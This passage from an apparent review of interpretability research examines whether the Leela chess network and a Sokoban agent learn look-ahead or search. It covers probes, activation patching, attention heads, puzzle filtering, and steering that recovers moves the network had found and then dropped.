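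The gap shows that training made the third move much easier for the probe to read. But the comparison does little to rule out the pattern explanation, because the untrained copy has learned no chess patterns. A trained network might represent many facts about the present position, such as which squares give check and which escape squares the king has, and the probe might combine them into a good guess at the third move. The probe is simple, which limits how well it can combine such facts, and the patching results make it more likely that the network uses what the probe reads.

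No experiment has combined the two kinds of evidence by changing only the information that the probe reads. In the interview with Filan, Jenner said that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often harms Leela's play, but that other changes of similar size harm it as much. The team also had no result in which adding a vector from the probe made Leela choose a different move. Such a result would be stronger evidence than a loss of accuracy, because far fewer changes would make a network prepare for a particular alternative than would make it play worse.

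### Solved puzzles and sacrifices

The filter makes the dataset unrepresentative. Lichess selects puzzles that have a single winning move, and the team used only 2.5% of those. In a comment on the announcement, Jenner wrote that the mechanisms seem to be much rarer in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions, which add up over a game. We therefore can't infer from these experiments how much of that strength depends on look-ahead.

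The paper states that the researchers chose the filter's thresholds by looking at puzzles and did not tune them on results from inside the network. The announcement adds that early results on unfiltered puzzles were noisy and became cleaner as soon as the team removed the easy ones. These accounts are compatible, but the second suggests that the reported averages are high partly because the team had learned where the effect was strong. That does not make the effect an artefact, because the filter does not select for look-ahead mechanisms, as Sandmann and colleagues point out. It uses only the two networks' move probabilities and does not favour puzzles where h4 matters more than some other square. Sandmann and colleagues later found similar patterns in puzzles where Leela's final answer is wrong.

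The filter also selects for sacrifices. In the knight puzzle, White's knight moves to g6 and Black's pawn captures it there, so the first and second moves have the same target square. The same is true of 83% of the filtered puzzles but only 47% of the original ones, probably because the weak network has trouble with moves that give up a piece. All the effects are weaker when the two target squares differ.

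The overlap matters most for the claim about L12H12. When the first two moves share a target, a connection from h4 to g6 could relate to either the knight's move or the pawn's reply. The researchers examined the puzzles with different targets separately. In those puzzles, cutting the connection to the second-move square had even less effect than cutting the one to the first-move square, so the first move is probably the one that matters. But zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights did more damage than zeroing the single connection, the reverse of the main result. L12H12 may have a different function when there is no recapture. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, likewise found that the head matters mainly when the first two targets coincide, and that it matters more when the line ends in checkmate.

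### The missing reply

The opponent's move plays a surprisingly small part in these results. In the knight puzzle, the rook can give mate only because Black's pawn has left the h-file with a capture. A program that stepped through the line would have to represent that capture before it could evaluate the rook move. Yet when the second move has its own target square, patching that square has no effect comparable to patching the third move's target square.

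Jenner and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The replies in their dataset are mostly obvious, and hiding the opponent's best reply from the network would not make the player's first move look worse. The method may also play a role, because patching detects only information that differs between the true and altered positions. If the pawn would capture the knight in both, swapping the activations that represent the capture would change little, even if the network relied on them. Cruz found that probes can read the second move from the activations, so the network seems to contain this information, but it is unclear whether the network uses it to reach the third move.

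The experiments also don't show in what order the network considers the moves. In the interview with Filan, Jenner described two possibilities. Leela might start from an attractive future move, such as the rook's mate, and look for a first move that prepares it, or it might start from several possible first moves and evaluate each by its best continuation.

### Look-ahead or a very detailed pattern

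A reader of the announcement argued, using the knight puzzle as an example, that even the causal results are compatible with pattern recognition. A network that had learned when this sacrifice usually works could, with more training, learn the exceptions, such as a black bishop that can drop back to h6 or a black knight that guards h4. That network would also need information about h4, and removing it would damage the network's choice just as it damages Leela's. On this view, look-ahead differs from pattern recognition in how the network gets the information. A general procedure would play through the moves and discover a defence it had never met in training, which a learned pattern would miss.

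Jenner replied that there is a continuous range between learning a specific pattern and learning a general method. A network might learn the pattern for one exact set of squares, for any rook mate on the h-file, for rook mates on any file, or for any piece that traps another. At some point, the pattern becomes a fairly general method. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle, citing mechanisms, especially attention heads, that it uses across many different positions.

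This sharing is good evidence against the narrowest kind of pattern. L12H12 links the squares of the first and third moves wherever they are on the board, and the probe uses the same matrices for every square and every puzzle. If the network had only learned unrelated rules, each tied to its own arrangement of pieces, there would be no obvious reason for their results to be stored in the same way. But the shared format does not show that the network calculates each line afresh, because many separate patterns could produce a common representation of the square of an upcoming move. To rule that out, researchers would need to know how the information gets to h4, and Jenner and colleagues say that they can't yet describe the algorithm.

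The researchers called their results an "existence proof" of learned look-ahead in the first version of the paper, from June 2024, and "clear evidence" in the final one. By the definition used here, the evidence of look-ahead is strong for many of the selected puzzles. It comes from different methods that point to the same square, in neighbouring layers. The researchers caution that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly, so the result may not carry over to networks trained on other tasks.

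### The best third move and Leela's own third move

The paper describes the network as representing future optimal moves, but in the interview Jenner described it as representing the moves the network is likely to make. The best move in a position depends only on the rules of chess, while the move Leela would make also depends on Leela, which sometimes plays badly.

In this dataset, the best third move is always the one Leela would choose, because the filter requires Leela to give at least 50% probability to each of the player's moves when it receives the corresponding position as input. In the knight puzzle, for example, rook to h4 is both the best move after the pawn captures and the move Leela would choose there. The probe's training labels fit both descriptions, so its 92% accuracy isn't evidence for one over the other. To separate them, researchers would need positions that the filter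 removes, in which Leela finds the right first move but would go wrong on the third. They could then check which of the two third moves the probe predicts.

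## How far Leela looks ahead, and whether it searches

The first experiments on Leela examined one line of play, up to its third move. They left open whether the network represents moves further ahead, and whether it compares several lines, which would make its look-ahead a search. Cruz investigated both questions using the same 15-layer network.

### Later moves and the squares they share

Cruz sorts puzzles by which moves share a target square. The first move's target is numbered 1, and each new target gets the next number. The knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle because its first two moves share a target and its third has a new one. Three-move lines can take three other forms.

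| Type | Example | Effect of patching the third-move square | Heads that matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | knight to g6, pawn takes on g6, rook to h4 | largest | L12H12 |
| 123 | bishop checks on b5, king steps to f8, rook takes on d8 | smaller | none stands out |
| 122 | rook checks on e8, bishop blocks on f8, rook takes on f8 | smallest | none stands out |
| 111 | rook takes on d5, pawn takes back, knight takes on d5 | same square as the first move | L11H10 and L11H13 |

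In 112 puzzles, patching L12H12 lowers the log odds of the correct move by 0.73, which would reduce a probability of 50% to about 33%. No other head has as large an effect in any of the four puzzle types. In 122 and 123 puzzles, no single head has much effect, so the network must use a different or more distributed mechanism.

Longer lines mostly follow the same rule, which is that the importance of a move's target square depends on how it relates to the targets of the two moves before it. In an 11223 puzzle, the player gives up a piece, gives up another on a different square, and then makes the decisive move somewhere else. The third, fourth and fifth moves follow the same pattern as the knight sacrifice, and patching the fifth-move square has a strong effect. The effect is moderate in 11234 puzzles and barely visible in 11233 puzzles, where the fifth move captures the piece the opponent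 has just moved.

L12H12 also largely fits this rule. In 11223 and 11234 puzzles, it carries information from the fifth-move square directly to the first-move square. Cruz infers that the network has learned a general mechanism that can apply to moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7. But in 12334 puzzles, the head links the third move to the first, not the fifth to the first as the rule predicts. L12H12 also matters most in lines that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, plays a similar role mainly in other lines. The network's look-ahead seems more like a set of overlapping mechanisms, each reused in many positions, than a single procedure for following a line.

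Cruz collected about 2,200 puzzles for the seventh move, which is the player's fourth in the line, counting the present one. The accuracy of the probes falls with each later move, and for the seventh it is only slightly better than on a network with random parameters. Patching the seventh-move square has a small effect that varies with the type of puzzle. The paper's claim that Leela considers up to seven moves ahead is therefore at the limit of what these methods can detect.

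The choice of puzzles may partly explain why this last result is weak. Cruz required Leela to assign at least 50% probability to each of the first three moves but set no such condition for the later ones. In some puzzles, Leela may therefore expect a different seventh move from the one the probe was trained to find.

In 12345 puzzles, the probes predicted the fourth move (the opponent's) less accurately than the fifth (the player's). The opponent may have had more choice on the fourth move, because the filter kept only puzzles with a predictable second move and did not check the fourth. Without that explanation, the result would be odd if the network worked through the line in order.

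### Two lines in one position

To test whether Leela considers more than one line, Cruz selected Lichess puzzles in which it was split between two. Leela had to give at least 30% probability to each of two first moves and, in each line, at least 70% to one reply and then to one third move. The first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares, and one line had to be the puzzle's solution. Cruz also excluded checkmates, which the network seems to handle differently. Only 609 of about four million puzzles qualified.

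Cruz then patched in activations, one square at a time, from an altered position in which both lines fail. If Leela uses the third-move square of line B to evaluate that line, patching that square should make Leela less likely to play B's first move and more likely to play A's. This often happened, and in both directions. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with a single line, and each of the four puzzle types in the published results has only 36 to 111 examples.

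Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers alternative lines, and it is good evidence that information about both lines is present and affects the choice. Whether the network compares them is harder to say, because the output would produce the same shift by itself. Write $s_m$ for Leela's score for move $m$ before the softmax. The log odds of move A are

$$\log\frac{p_A}{1-p_A} = s_A - \log\sum_{m \ne A} e^{s_m}$$

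If patching lowers $s_B$, the log odds of A rise even if $s_A$ stays the same. Suppose A and B each have a probability of 45% and all other moves share the remaining 10%. Lowering $s_B$ by 1 raises A's probability to about 63%. To show that the lines interact before the output, an experimenter would have to show that damaging line B changes $s_A$ itself. The published measurements are in log odds, which combine changes in $s_A$ with changes in the scores of other moves.

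L12H12 also suggests that the lines coexist. When both lines are sacrifices, the head moves information from each line's third-move square to that line's first-move square, and little information crosses between the lines. Cruz did see crossing in some handmade positions with two different mates, but Leela did not always choose either mate in those positions.

In the interview with Filan, Jenner described an unpublished test that avoids the problem with move probabilities by using Leela's evaluation of the position. The team set up a few puzzles in which two different first moves led to much the same checkmate. When they intervened on one of these moves, the evaluation still showed a win. When they intervened on both, it fell by more than the two separate effects would suggest. Jenner compared this to a logical "or", or to taking a maximum, because either mate is enough to win. A search program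 combines the player's options in the same way.

But a network that adds up evidence can give the same result, because a probability can't rise above 1. Suppose a position has log odds of −2 for a win, and each mating pattern adds 5. The chance of winning is then 12% with neither pattern, 95% with one, and almost 100% with both. Removing either pattern alone seems to do little, even though the network adds their effects rather than taking a maximum. The team would have to repeat the test on many puzzles and measure the effect on a scale that doesn't level off.

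### Separate pathways for rival moves

The experiments so far looked at squares or heads that the researchers had chosen in advance. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, instead tried to follow the whole calculation behind a move. They ran a newer, wider Leela network, also with 15 layers, without tree search.

A transcoder replaces the part of a layer that processes each square separately, reproducing its output as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A sparse attention module does the same for the part that moves information between squares, and also shows which squares each feature draws on. Each dictionary has 16,384 features, of which 30 are active on any one square. Some have simple meanings, such as "an opposing knight stands here" or "my bishop can reach this square". Others fit their descriptions less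 well. For example, a feature for squares where the player's queen or rook could give mate matched its rule only about 65% of the time.

To trace the pathway for a candidate move, the researchers remove each active feature in turn and measure how much the move's probability changes. They then build a separate causal graph for each move by keeping the most influential features and connecting two of them if removing the earlier one changes the later one.

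The researchers then compared the pathways of Leela's two most probable moves. Path overlap is the number of features the pathways share, divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 7.05% for the 100 most influential features of each move, so the two moves shared about 13 of their 100 features. Overlap was 1.63% when Leela gave one move a much higher probability, 8.39% when no move had a clearly higher probability, and 13.7% when both moves started from the same square. Randomly chosen sets of features would overlap by 0.17%.

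Path cohesion is the average relative change in later features when the researchers remove earlier features from the same pathway. Path coupling is the same measure when the removed features come from the other pathway. In the positions where Leela was confident, cohesion was 67.1% and coupling was only 1.8%.

Lin and colleagues conclude that Leela reasons about candidate moves in parallel. Judging by the figures, it seems to process rival moves largely separately, but part of this separation comes from the design of the output. Like the older network, this one computes a move's score from its source and target squares, which would favor collecting the evidence for different moves on different squares. Lin and colleagues find that influential features gather on those squares in the later layers. The confident positions are also weaker evidence because effects on unlikely moves are noisy.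 The researchers prefer to study moves with a probability above 25% for this reason, but the second move in these positions has, by definition, a probability of at most 10%.

Separate pathways also don't show that the network searches. A tree search evaluates its branches separately, but a collection of unrelated patterns, each favoring a different move, would also produce separate pathways. Low coupling is, if anything, mild evidence against extensive comparison inside the network, since comparing moves would require information about one to affect the calculation for another.

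One traced pathway contains a recognisable line of play. In a puzzle with the same knight sacrifice on g6 and rook mate on h4, features for a rook attack were active at h4, and later features carried this information to g6. The pathway also included the black h-pawn's control of g6. This is a useful addition because patching had shown little sign that the opponent's reply matters. However, the pawn already controls g6 on the present board, so the pathway needn't represent the capture as a move.

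### A missed mate in one

In the main worked example, White can checkmate immediately by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. Leela assigns this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7.

The network has much of the information it needs to find the mate. White's bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7, and features in three layers carry information about the bishop's control of h7 to that square. Blocking this information lowers the probability of the mating move from 28.8% to 23.4%. Leela also encodes that Black's rook on f7 does not defend h7. When the researchers copied the feature for the rook's defence onto h7, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%.

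Surprisingly, removing White's own pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate, raises the probability of the mating move to 91.7%. Deleting only the feature that detects the pawn has almost the same effect, raising it to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower original probability to features about the safety of White's king and queen, and argue that Leela gives too much weight to its defensive position.

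A program that checked every legal move for mate could not make this mistake, because the pawn on g2 would not affect the result. Here, at least, Leela seems to weigh features against one another, and a decisive fact about one move doesn't determine its choice. But such failures are rare. The same network solved 99.6% of 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles from Lichess.

### The case against learned search

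The reader who had argued that Leela only recognises multi-move patterns followed up in September 2024 with a test based on the network's two outputs. If Leela chooses the first move of a mating line because it has found the mate, its value output should also indicate a winning position. The value could stay low if Leela chooses the move from patterns alone.

The critic collected 193,704 chess problems from the website of a German association of problem composers. Composed problems are useful because they look unlike ordinary games and usually require calculation. After removing problems with invented rules and checking the solutions with Stockfish, the critic kept the 1,895 positions that had exactly one winning move. In 1,274 of these, White could force mate in fewer than ten moves. Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the positions.

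Its other results did not look like calculation:

- Leela solved deeper mates more often than shallow ones, whereas people and search programs usually find deep mates harder.
- In the mates it solved, its average predicted chance of winning was about 40%, however long the mate was. In those it missed, the figure was about 30%.
- When White was far behind in material, the predicted chance of winning fell to nearly zero, even where Leela had found the winning move.

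The critic concluded that deliberate calculation can't account for a substantial part of Leela's skill, but accepted that the results are also consistent with look-ahead helping occasionally.

The result about depth is the least persuasive. The critic suggested that short problems may have more surprising first moves because their composers have fewer later moves in which to be clever. The trend is the opposite on ordinary Lichess puzzles, where the newer network tested by Lin and colleagues solved 97.0% of mates in two, 89.0% of mates in three, 77.6% of mates in four and 70.7% of mates in five. This decline doesn't establish that the network searches either, since longer mates also involve more complicated patterns.

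The value results are stronger evidence, because they show that Leela often finds the first move of a forced win even though its value estimate doesn't reflect the win. Jenner replied that these problems are probably too hard for Leela. In many of them, the right first move may look natural for reasons unrelated to the solution, so Leela finds it partly by luck. Jenner and colleagues had filtered their own puzzles to avoid such cases. The critic had considered a similar filter but expected the objection that the test used only puzzles chosen to be hard for such networks.

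### Where the disagreement lies

Jenner and the critic nearly agree on how much of Leela's strength comes from look-ahead. Jenner thought it quite plausible that the share is small, and objected only to ruling out a large one. Later work on the newer network suggests that improving at puzzles doesn't always make a network a stronger player. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a copy on puzzles alone, it made the largest tactical gains in their study but lost roughly 260 Elo points.

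Jenner and the critic's factual disagreement is about how a network would handle unfamiliar tactics. The critic proposed training a network both to choose moves and to predict whether a position contains a forced mate, with one tactical idea left out of the mate-prediction examples but kept in the move-choice examples. A network that looks ahead could follow its own preferred moves to the end and recognise the mate, while one that relies on patterns could not. The critic expected the trained network to fail almost completely on mates that use the missing idea. In the exchange below the announcement by Jenner and colleagues, Jenner expected it to succeed if the idea was narrow, and was less sure about a broad one. But Jenner's reason was that both outputs share most of the network, so even success would not convince both of them that the network looks ahead.

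They also disagree about whether Leela compares several lines. Jenner strongly suspects that it sometimes does.

Jenner and the critic largely agree about what the network is like, and much of their remaining disagreement is over what counts as search. The critic reserves the word for a general method that works on combinations unlike anything in training, and expects a network learning such a method to reach a turning point where it discards much of its stored knowledge. Jenner sees a continuous scale between patterns and general methods, with no obvious turning point. If there is one, Jenner would also place Leela below it, since most of Leela's parameters probably store knowledge and patterns.

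The critic's results don't rule out search in the weaker sense used here, which only requires comparing several lines of play. The evidence from Cruz and from Jenner's unpublished test makes this kind of search plausible but doesn't establish it.

### What a search in fifteen layers would look like

Leela can't do more computation on a difficult position, because every forward pass has the same 15 layers. Any search would therefore have to handle many possibilities at once. A commenter on the announcement by Jenner and colleagues suggested looking for something like a beam search, which keeps a limited number of promising lines and extends them together.

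Experiments on simpler tasks show that a network with a fixed number of layers can carry out such a procedure. In the 2024 paper *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, the network learned to find paths through branching diagrams by working backwards from the goal, one step per layer. When the path was too long for its layers, it traced several pieces in parallel and joined them, and beyond a certain length it used simple rules of thumb. The transformers in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) used a faster method. For each point in a graph, they stored the set of points reachable from it, and they merged these sets in later layers. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a mathematical construction in which each additional layer doubles the distance the network can check.

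So 15 layers are enough to reach a seventh move, at least in principle, and parallel calculation is compatible with search. The number of possibilities is a more serious limit. The input in these tasks lists every connection, but in chess the network would have to work out each future position within the activations of 64 squares, and the opponent chooses every second move. If Leela searches, it must consider very few lines and rely heavily on learned judgement to select them.

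A search and a set of parallel patterns should differ in how they treat the opponent's replies. If White has a promising sacrifice that either of two separate Black defences refutes, a search would rate the sacrifice as bad until both defences were removed, while patterns that add up evidence would rate it somewhat higher after the first was removed. Researchers could edit the representation of each defence separately, then both together, and measure the move's score before the network turns it into a probability. This would adapt Jenner's test with two mates to the opponent's replies.

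A beam search should also select which moves to examine. If Leela's early layers select a few candidate moves and its later layers work out their consequences, raising an unlikely candidate's score in the early layers should make the moves that follow it appear in the later ones. If the network computes all its patterns regardless of these scores, the edit would change that candidate's score without producing any new line of play.

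A third test, from *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025), gave a different chess network positions far from its training data. The network consistently chose legal moves and found good ones in unusual puzzles, but it was weaker than programs with explicit search at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. Such a network can apply what it has learned in new settings, but good moves alone don't show whether it found them by following a line of moves.

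In a sharper version, researchers would train a network on games from which they had removed every position where a bishop blocks a rook's mate, while keeping ordinary bishop moves and other ways of blocking a check. They would then give it the position with the knight sacrifice and a black bishop able to drop back to h6. If the network rejected the sacrifice, and erasing its representation of the bishop's move made it choose the sacrifice, it would have combined familiar moves into a refutation absent from its training data.

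## When Leela finds the right line and plays another move

Jenner and colleagues tested only puzzles that Leela solves, where the line they found in the activations is also the line Leela plays. The two lines can differ. In one Lichess puzzle, Black can sacrifice the queen by taking a piece on f1 with check. White recaptures, and a black rook gives mate on d1. Late in the network, the queen sacrifice has a probability of 88%, but in the output it has only 6%, and Leela's top move is a quiet queen retreat to c8, which loses.

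Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek came across such cases while studying whether Leela refines its answer smoothly from layer to layer (*Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, 2025). By November 2026 they had retitled the paper and revised it to focus mainly on why the network loses moves it seems to have found.

### A move distribution from every layer

Each of Leela's layers has two steps, attention and then a feed-forward step that processes each square separately. Both steps add their output to the activations they receive, and the network rescales the sum:

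$$h' = \operatorname{Norm}\big(a\,h + \operatorname{Attn}(h)\big), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = \operatorname{Norm}\big(a\,h' + \operatorname{FF}(h')\big)$$

Here $a$ is a constant of about 2.34. Because each step adds to a running total, researchers can stop adding at any layer and see which move ranks highest at that point. This technique, known as the logit lens, comes from research on language models. To read out a given layer, Sandmann and colleagues set $\operatorname{Attn}$ and $\operatorname{FF}$ to zero in all later layers, keep the rescaling, and pass the activations of all 64 squares to the policy output, which gives a probability for every legal move. Some versions train a separate decoder for each layer to reproduce the network's final answer, but that would tend to hide the differences between layers that matter here.

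To test whether these distributions mean anything, the researchers had them play chess against each other. The layers are numbered from 0 to 14.

| Policy read out after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| the input, before any layer | 351 |
| layer 0 | 609 |
| layer 5 | 993 |
| layer 10 | 1082 |
| layer 11 | 1117 |
| layer 12 | 1356 |
| layer 13 | 1670 |
| layer 14 (the full network) | 2268 |

Strength rises quickly in the early layers, barely changes in the middle layers and then climbs steeply, with the last layer adding about 600 points. This orderly pattern suggests that the readout picks up something real. The low early ratings are harder to interpret, because training fitted the policy output only to the last layer's activations. An early layer may hold useful information in a form that this output can't decode.

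The ranking of moves changes across the layers, rather than the layers simply growing more confident in one answer. Their rankings barely correlate with the final one until about layer 12, while the spread of probabilities stays roughly constant. In one puzzle that Leela solves with a knight sacrifice, the early layers favour captures, layers 9 and 10 favour a queen check that loses the queen, and layer 12 favours a quiet rook move. The knight sacrifice reaches 49% probability after layer 13 and 88% in the output.

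### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the right first move ranks first after some intermediate layer but not in the output. To collect hard examples, they filtered the Lichess database much as Jenner and colleagues did. They also required the full network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the preceding moves have been played. In the queen puzzle, for instance, Leela has to give the rook mate more than 50% after White has recaptured on f1. This excludes puzzles where Leela could not have finished the line.

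The search found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones under the same criteria. The proportion of forgotten puzzles is high partly because the filter selects hard positions. The published solve and recovery rates imply that Leela forgets about 450 puzzles in a general collection of 10,000. Forgetting also occurs in the other Leela networks the researchers examined, although they ran their causal tests on only one network.

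In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, but in 68.3% Leela's top move is quiet. In an earlier version of the dataset, 88.6% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, compared with 26.4% of the solutions to solved puzzles in the general collection.

A correct move in an intermediate layer can still be a lucky guess. The queen sacrifice on f1 already leads with 46% after layer 0, when the network has had almost no chance to work anything out. It is a capture, and the early layers rate captures of all kinds highly. Finding out whether look-ahead contributes to these intermediate solutions required repeating the earlier causal tests.

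### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

All three tests gave results similar to those on solved puzzles. In the patching test, the third move's target square again had an unusually large effect, which faded after layer 11. The researchers counted look-ahead as present if patching that square lowered the log odds of the right move further than 95% of patches to random squares did. By this measure, it was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles suitable for the test.

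They also zeroed the single attention weight in L12H12 that links the third move's target square to the first's. This lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the forgotten puzzles. In 61.6% of them, it had a larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. In the queen puzzle, it cut the final probability of the sacrifice from 5.8% to 1.0%. So the rook move to d1 still raises the sacrifice's probability in the output, but not enough for Leela to play it. Two of the other heads Cruz had identified behaved similarly, and two more had no visible effect.

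The probes for the third move reached 79% accuracy on forgotten puzzles and 90% on solved ones. Probes on an untrained network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap may come from the positions themselves.

These tests show that the information is present and affects the right move's score. The researchers then tested whether the intermediate solution depends on it, using 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the right move still led after layer 13. Cutting the L12H12 connection removed the move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% for cutting all the head's other connections. Also cutting the matching connection in a second head raised the figure to 44.4%. These figures are lower bounds on how often the lead depends on look-ahead, since the information can take other routes. However, the right move kept its lead without either connection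 in more than half of the puzzles, and some of those leads may depend little on look-ahead.

Leela's value output usually misses the win too. In the queen puzzle, it gives Black a 1.4% chance of winning before the sacrifice and 99.8% after it. Across the forgotten puzzles, the average is 21.6% before the right move and 75.6% after it. The critic in the previous section took low values in winning positions as evidence that Leela had not calculated the line. Sandmann and colleagues offer another explanation. The value output learns to predict the results of games, so it should reflect the moves that a player like Leela is likely to make:

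$$V(s) \approx \sum_m \pi(m \mid s)\, V(s \to m)$$

Here $\pi(m \mid s)$ is the policy's probability for move $m$ in position $s$, and $V(s \to m)$ is the value, for the same player, of the position after that move. On the forgotten puzzles, the right-hand side gives an average winning chance of 23.0%, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. So a winning position can get a low value because Leela will probably not play the winning move. This explains only part of the critic's results, since the values there averaged about 40% even when Leela chose the right first move.

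### A late shift towards safe play

Since look-ahead still works in these puzzles, something else must be outweighing it. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe moves. To measure such preferences, they used the terms of Stockfish 8's scoring formula, which also supplied many of the concepts in the AlphaZero study. If $c(s)$ is the score of position $s$ on one of these terms, such as king safety, then the preference of layer $\ell$ for that term is

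$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m) - c(s)\big]$$

where $s_m$ is the position after move $m$. Suppose a layer gives 60% to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 40% to one that worsens it by 10. Its preference for king safety is then $0.6 \times 20 - 0.4 \times 10 = 8$.

Across 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opposing king. The late layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. This matches the pattern in the forgotten puzzles, but a correlation across layers is not enough to conclude that the shift causes the errors.

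The researchers therefore steered the network against it. For each term, they calculated the direction in which a small change to a layer's activations would most increase the full network's preference, averaged over ordinary positions. They then added this direction to the activations of all 64 squares, scaled by a strength $\alpha$ times the layer's average activation length. The best setting reduced the weight on countering the opponent's threats, at layer 13 with $\alpha = -0.5$. The added vector is half as long as a typical activation, which is a large change.

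The researchers selected this setting on the general collection and then applied it to the forgotten puzzles, leaving out the 53 that appear in both. Leela solved 71.7% of the remaining 8,595. It had failed all of these puzzles before, so this test couldn't show whether steering makes Leela fail puzzles it could already solve. On the general collection, Leela solved 519 more puzzles with steering but lost 129 that it had previously solved. When the researchers chose the steering strength on one half of the collection and tested it on the other, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%.

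In a control test, steering with 50 random directions, at strengths chosen in the same way, had far less effect on average than steering against safe play. The gain therefore does not come simply from disturbing the network.

A more serious worry is that puzzles favour aggressive moves. If nearly every solution is a capture, a check or a sacrifice, steering the network towards such moves will raise its score even if it has calculated nothing. Steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, and it can't have done so by restoring a lost solution. But it recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in the same collection, so having found the move earlier seems to matter.

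Sandmann and colleagues checked how well each Stockfish term distinguishes captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Terms that do this better also tend to steer better, but three of the four safety terms had a larger effect than this relationship predicts. The effect of the fourth, the safety of the player's own king, was only slightly larger than predicted, and this term helped only in the last layers.

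Steering at layer 2 recovered 240 forgotten puzzles. In these puzzles, the right move's probability stayed close to its usual values through the intermediate layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds appeared only in the last layer. Steering therefore seems to work mainly by weakening the late shift, rather than by helping the network find the move. The researchers have not identified the components that produce the shift.

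### What the training target would have been

Leela is trained to match a tree search, not to solve puzzles. If the search favored quiet moves in these positions, playing them would be consistent with Leela's training. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search on every forgotten puzzle, with the settings used to generate the network's training data. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the right move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. In 77.5% of the puzzles, the policy's training loss showed that the move distribution after layer 13 was closer to the search's distribution than the final output was.

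This rules out the explanation that the target for these positions favoured the safe move, but training could still have caused the error. The positions probably never occurred in training, and the network uses the same parameters for every position, so a preference for safety could lower the average loss and still be wrong here.

The last layer helps more often than it hurts, even on hard puzzles. Among the 23,601 solved puzzles, the right move ranked first after layer 13 in only 76.7%, so the last layer moved it into first place in the other 5,500 or so. It moved the right move out of first place in about 3,800 forgotten puzzles. The last layer can't have caused all the forgetting, because in the other forgotten puzzles the right move had already lost its lead by layer 13.

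In normal play, the tree search corrects most of these errors, because the value output rates the position as winning once the search tries the right move. The full engine finds the right move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles when limited to eight positions, and in 97.8% when limited to 800.

### What a probe for a later move predicts

A later move that a probe reads from the activations may belong to a line the network won't play. In the queen puzzle, a probe could correctly identify d1 as the target of Black's next move in the winning line. But that would be a wrong forecast of Leela's play, because Leela retreats the queen instead of starting that line.

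The probe starts from the first move's target square. On forgotten puzzles, the researchers took that square from the solution, because Leela's top move was different. The probe therefore predicts where the third move will land if the first lands on a given square, such as f1. On solved puzzles, that prediction also describes what Leela will do, provided the opponent replies as expected.

In forgotten puzzles, the moves Leela will play differ from those it would play if it had started the right line. The 50% filter again ensures that the moves it would play on that line match the best moves, so these puzzles can't be used to distinguish the two. Both distinctions matter for whether such information is about the network itself, which a later section discusses.

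Anyone using a probe to predict a network's behaviour would have to test it against the moves the network goes on to make, including in positions where it errs. The probes here tested only for the continuation of the solution. A second set, trained on the moves Leela would make after the quiet move it chose, could show whether the activations also contain the line it is about to play.

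## Reading and changing the plans of a Sokoban agent

Two teams trained probes to predict what a Sokoban agent would go on to do, whereas the probes on Leela learned to predict a puzzle's solution, which Leela doesn't always play. The teams then edited the agent's activations to replace one plan with another, and checked whether its behaviour followed the new plan.

### The puzzle and the agent

Sokoban is a one-player puzzle. In the levels that most of this research uses, the player moves around an 8×8 area with walls, four boxes and four target squares, and has to get every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there. If that corner isn't a target, the level can no longer be solved, but the player can keep moving until time runs out.

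Bush and colleagues built a set of levels that shows why Sokoban demands foresight. The only entrance to a corridor is a target, with a box right next to it. One push would put the box on the target and earn an immediate reward, but the box would then block the way to another box and target at the far end of the corridor. The player has to push the first box aside and fill the near target later.

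Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced the DRC agent and trained it on Sokoban at DeepMind. The version that most later work examines chooses a move in four steps:

1. A small network converts the board into 32 numbers for each square.
2. Three layers each update a memory laid out like the board, also with 32 numbers per square. A square's new numbers depend mainly on the encoded board, the layer's earlier state and the output of the layer below, at that square and its eight neighbours.
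3. The agent goes through the three layers twice more, feeding the top layer's output back into the bottom one. Each pass is called a tick.
4. The output layers convert the result into a probability for each move and an estimate of future reward.

If $i_t$ is the encoded board at time $t$, $s_t$ the contents of all the memories and $f$ one tick, then

$$s_t = f\big(f\big(f(s_{t-1}, i_t),\, i_t\big),\, i_t\big)$$

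Because $s_t$ carries over to the next move, the agent can spread a calculation over several moves, which Leela's network can't do.

The agent learns by trial and error. It earns 10 points for solving a level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target, and it loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. Unlike Leela, whose training targets came from a tree search, this agent had no search to imitate, so if it plans, it must have learned to do so from rewards alone.

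### Signs of planning in the agent's behaviour

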